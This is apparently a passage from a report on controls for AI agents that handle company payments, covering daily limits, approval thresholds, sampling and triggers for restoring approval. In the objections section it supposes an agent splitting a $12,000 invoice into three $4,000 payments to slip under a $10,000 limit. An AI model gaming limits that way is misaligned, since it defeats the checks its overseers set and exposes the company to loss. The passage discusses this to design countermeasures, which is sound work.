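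As with two reviewers, multiplying the probabilities for several controls is safe only if the controls fail independently. Vasarhelyi notes that Bodnar questioned this assumption in 1975.

### Stopping the next payment

A company that pays only by wire still needs detection, because a faulty agent keeps adding to the exposed amount until somebody stops the agent. The cost table can make detection look unnecessary for such a company because the formula treats that amount as fixed.

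Suppose an agent starts making 50 wrong payments an hour, each for $5,000. If nobody notices for eight hours, it sends $2 million. A daily limit of $250,000, enforced outside the agent, would stop it after the first hour.

If the limit resets each morning, a faulty agent can still send $250,000 every day, or $1.25 million in a five-day week. If someone finds the fault on the first evening, the loss stays at $250,000, even if the company recovers none of the money. The $1 million difference is 50 times the detection system's annual cost of $20,000.

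A company can set its daily limit by dividing the loss it could bear by the number of days it might take to notice a fault. GAO's *Federal Internal Control Standards* calls for managers to define risk tolerances in measurable terms and to consider the size, pace and duration of a risk's impact. If Fabrikam could bear a loss of $500,000 and might take two days to notice a fault, its daily limit should be no more than $250,000, or $100,000 if it might take five days.

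A single limit on the day's total may be useless for a larger company. The company with 100,000 payments a year pays out about $2 million on an ordinary working day, so a limit high enough for normal business would let the faulty agent send $2 million before stopping it. This company needs narrower limits. It could cap payments to each established supplier at the amount on that supplier's open invoices, and set a low combined daily limit for all accounts it first paid within the last 90 days.

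### Controls for each kind of action

The table applies the time condition and the cost formula to actions that companies might give an agent. It classifies each control as preventive or detective relative to the action in the first column, so a check on a draft invoice counts as detective even though it comes before the payment.

| Action | Main control | Supporting controls | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
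| Reading data | Preventive: access only to the records the task needs | Log of what the agent opened | Nobody can call back leaked bank details |
| Drafting invoices | Detective: three-way match and review of failed matches | Daily cap on drafts; count of corrections | A wrong draft costs little until someone approves it |
| Posting to the ledger | Detective: reconciliation and sample checks | Block on very large entries; reversing entries | The company can correct its own books |
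| Creating suppliers | Preventive: a person confirms that the supplier is real | Hold on the first payment; monthly list of new suppliers | Later checks rely on the record |
| Changing bank details | Preventive: a person calls a number already on file | Notice to the old contact; hold on the next payment | One false number diverts every later payment |
| Small repeat payments | Detective: nightly duplicate search and sample checks | Automatic checks before release; daily limits; reversals | Individual approval costs more than it saves |
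| Large or first payments | Preventive: a person approves the payee, account and amount | Holding period; payment notice to the supplier | One error can cost more than a year of controls |
| Refunds | Preventive: money goes only to the original card or account, up to the original price | Limit per customer; weekly review of refund rates | Customers have little reason to report an undeserved refund |
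| Treasury transfers | Preventive: the bank allows only the company's own accounts | Two people's approval for any other account; same-day balance check | The sums are large and wires are final |

GAO also lists avoidance, or not doing the risky thing at all, as a response to risk. A company that changes only three suppliers' bank details a month can keep agents out of that job.

COSO describes a ledger error for which later review was good enough. A supplier switched from monthly to quarterly bills, and an AI process that estimated expenses from past invoices failed to record the monthly cost. Accountants caught the omission in their month-end analysis, but it delayed closing the books and contributed to an adjustment the next month. However, a ledger posting that can trigger a payment needs the controls for payments.

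The faster errors build up, the more often a company needs to review the ledger. *Optimal Timing of Account Audits in Internal Control* calculates the minimum audit frequency that keeps accumulated error within managers' tolerance at a chosen level of confidence. If an agent's errors average $2,000 a day and managers would tolerate $20,000, someone has to review the account roughly every ten days or more often. The interval should be shorter than this estimate because some days are worse than average and a review may leave some errors uncorrected.

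A company can also use the cost formula to set the line between small and large payments. Suppose one approval takes 90 seconds at $40 an hour, and so costs $1, and catches 80% of bad payments. If 0.1% of payments are bad and later checks would recover 54% of the money, approval saves more than it costs on payments above about $2,700. On a system where payments are final and later checks would recover only 9%, the line is about $1,400.

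Regular payments to a known account are usually safer than that. If only 0.01% of them are bad, both thresholds rise tenfold. The thresholds also rise if approvers pay little attention. When Anthropic tested permission prompts, people refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. If an approver caught that share of bad payments, checking a reversible payment would be worth $1 only above about $16,000. A company with inattentive approvers may therefore do better to give them fewer payments to check.

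The risk of a treasury transfer depends more on the destination than on the amount. If an agent mistakenly moves $3 million to another of Fabrikam's own accounts, the treasurer can move it back, perhaps after paying an overdraft fee, but if the agent sends $30,000 to a stranger, the treasurer can only ask for it back.

### When can later review replace approval?

Cuneo and colleagues separate an agent that needs approval for each consequential action from one that acts alone within an approved mandate. They require a new decision before a company widens an agent's authority, but let the company narrow it as a protective response. They have not tested their scheme in practice, but it is sensible to make authority harder to widen than to narrow, because an agent with too much authority can lose money permanently, while one with too little causes delay.

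The best evidence for letting the agent do more without approval is a low error rate in its proposals before anyone corrects them. Approvers' decisions are a poor measure of this rate because approvers miss errors. The company should have someone compare a random sample of proposals with the source documents, without seeing what the approver decided.

The number of proposals a company needs to check before dropping an approval depends on what an error would cost. For $200 repeat payments on the reversible system, dropping the $1 approval that catches 80% of bad payments saves money if fewer than about 1 in 74 payments are bad. A sample of about 220 proposals without an error would show this with 95% confidence. For $5,000 payments on a final system, the rate has to be below about 1 in 3,600, and showing that takes almost 11,000 proposals without an error. A company with 20 such payments a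 month would need 45 years to collect that many. Small repeat payments can therefore move to later review within weeks, while large first payments should probably keep their approval however well the agent does.

The company also needs evidence that later review works. Cuneo and colleagues point out that an absence of incidents is informative only if the company would have detected them. Before it stops requiring approval, the company should plant errors and see whether reviewers find them. It should also rehearse the whole response, from a planted bad payment to the call to the bank, and compare the time taken with the recovery window.

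Authority can also widen by accident. COSO lists "threshold creep" among the risks of automated posting. Four increases of 50% would raise a $1,000 limit to more than $5,000, even if none of them seemed large. If every increase expires after six months, somebody has to justify the whole limit again.

Any of these events should send an action back to prior approval:

- a payment to a wrong account, even if the company gets the money back
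- a new model, prompt or tool, until it has passed the same tests
- more corrections or reversals than the company's tolerance allows
- a review backlog longer than the recovery window
- a failed test with planted errors
- a switch to a faster payment method, such as from ACH to instant payments.

The company should agree on these triggers in advance, so that whoever is on duty can act without calling a meeting. The triggers should depend on actual errors, because an agent's risk scores can go out of date. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) models a system whose reliability drifts, so that the same score later carries a higher real risk. At Fabrikam, the number of payments marked "low risk" might stay the same while more of them go wrong.

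### Objections to this division

Managers may object that preventive controls slow the business down. Pal and Bhattacharya (2026), in *The Stochastic Gap*, tested this trade-off on a multinational company's purchasing log of 251,734 cases. They built a simple simulated agent from the first 80% of cases and tested it on the rest. The agent passed a decision to a person if the situation was rare, ambiguous or high in value. Otherwise, it took the step that had most often come next in the same situation.

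With a strict limit on ambiguity, the agent passed an average of 3.02 decisions per case to people, and 55.6% of cases finished without a wrong step by the agent. With a looser limit, it passed an average of 2.26 decisions to people, and 49.6% of cases finished without a wrong step. The strict limit therefore required about 13 more human decisions for each additional case without a wrong step. At three minutes per decision and $40 an hour, those 13 decisions would cost about $26.

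This much extra work is worthwhile if it prevents a lost payment, but Pal and Bhattacharya counted a step as wrong whenever it differed from the log, and many such differences would cost nothing. They also counted every decision passed to a person as correct, and a real AI agent would have more information than their simulated one. The test confirms that stricter checks take more work, but the amount needed to prevent a loss could be quite different in a real payments department.

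Their results do suggest that a company can save time by using automatic checks for a group of common steps, mostly around creating orders and recording goods and invoices. These steps made up only 13.4% of decisions but appeared in 69.1% of cases, so requiring a person at each one would interrupt most purchases. Staff can then focus on bank details and first payments. For urgent treasury transfers, the company can approve the destination accounts in advance so that nobody has to find a second approver shortly before payroll.

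Limits also create a reason to split payments. An agent told to get a $12,000 invoice paid might find that three payments of $4,000 pass a $10,000 limit. Limits on the total per supplier and per day can catch this. An impostor who knows the limits can stay under all of them, but splitting a theft into more payments makes it more likely that a random check will include one of them. If Fabrikam checks 5% of the payments below its limit, a thief who takes $100,000 in 20 payments has a 64% chance of having at least one checked. With 50 payments, the chance is 92%. The person checking still has to recognise the payment as false, and by then some of the money will be gone.

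The most serious objection to the cost formula is that it requires an agent's error rate, which nobody knows at the start. In the example, though, prevention is worthwhile even if the estimate is much too high. The example assumed that 100 of the 100,000 payments were bad, but adding prevention to detection is worth its $30,000 if at least 17 are bad on a reversible system, or 9 on a final one. The shares blocked and recovered are also guesses, so a company should try several values for each.

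Old records can show which steps an agent will have little experience with. Pal and Bhattacharya's log contained almost 1.6 million events, but more than 12% of the steps were of a kind that had fewer than 1,000 examples. A company could require approval for its own rare steps from the first day, before it has any data on the agent's errors.

Schwartau faced a similar problem with network defences. Nobody could measure how long they would hold, so Schwartau assumed that they gave no protection. A company can likewise assume that every payment by a new agent is wrong until someone checks it. Suppose Fabrikam limits its agent to $20,000 a day and someone reviews the payments every morning. A fault that starts just after one review could use up two days' limits before the next, so Fabrikam could lose at most $40,000. Fabrikam can calculate this without knowing the agent's error rate, and can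 raise the limit as it checks more of the agent's proposals.
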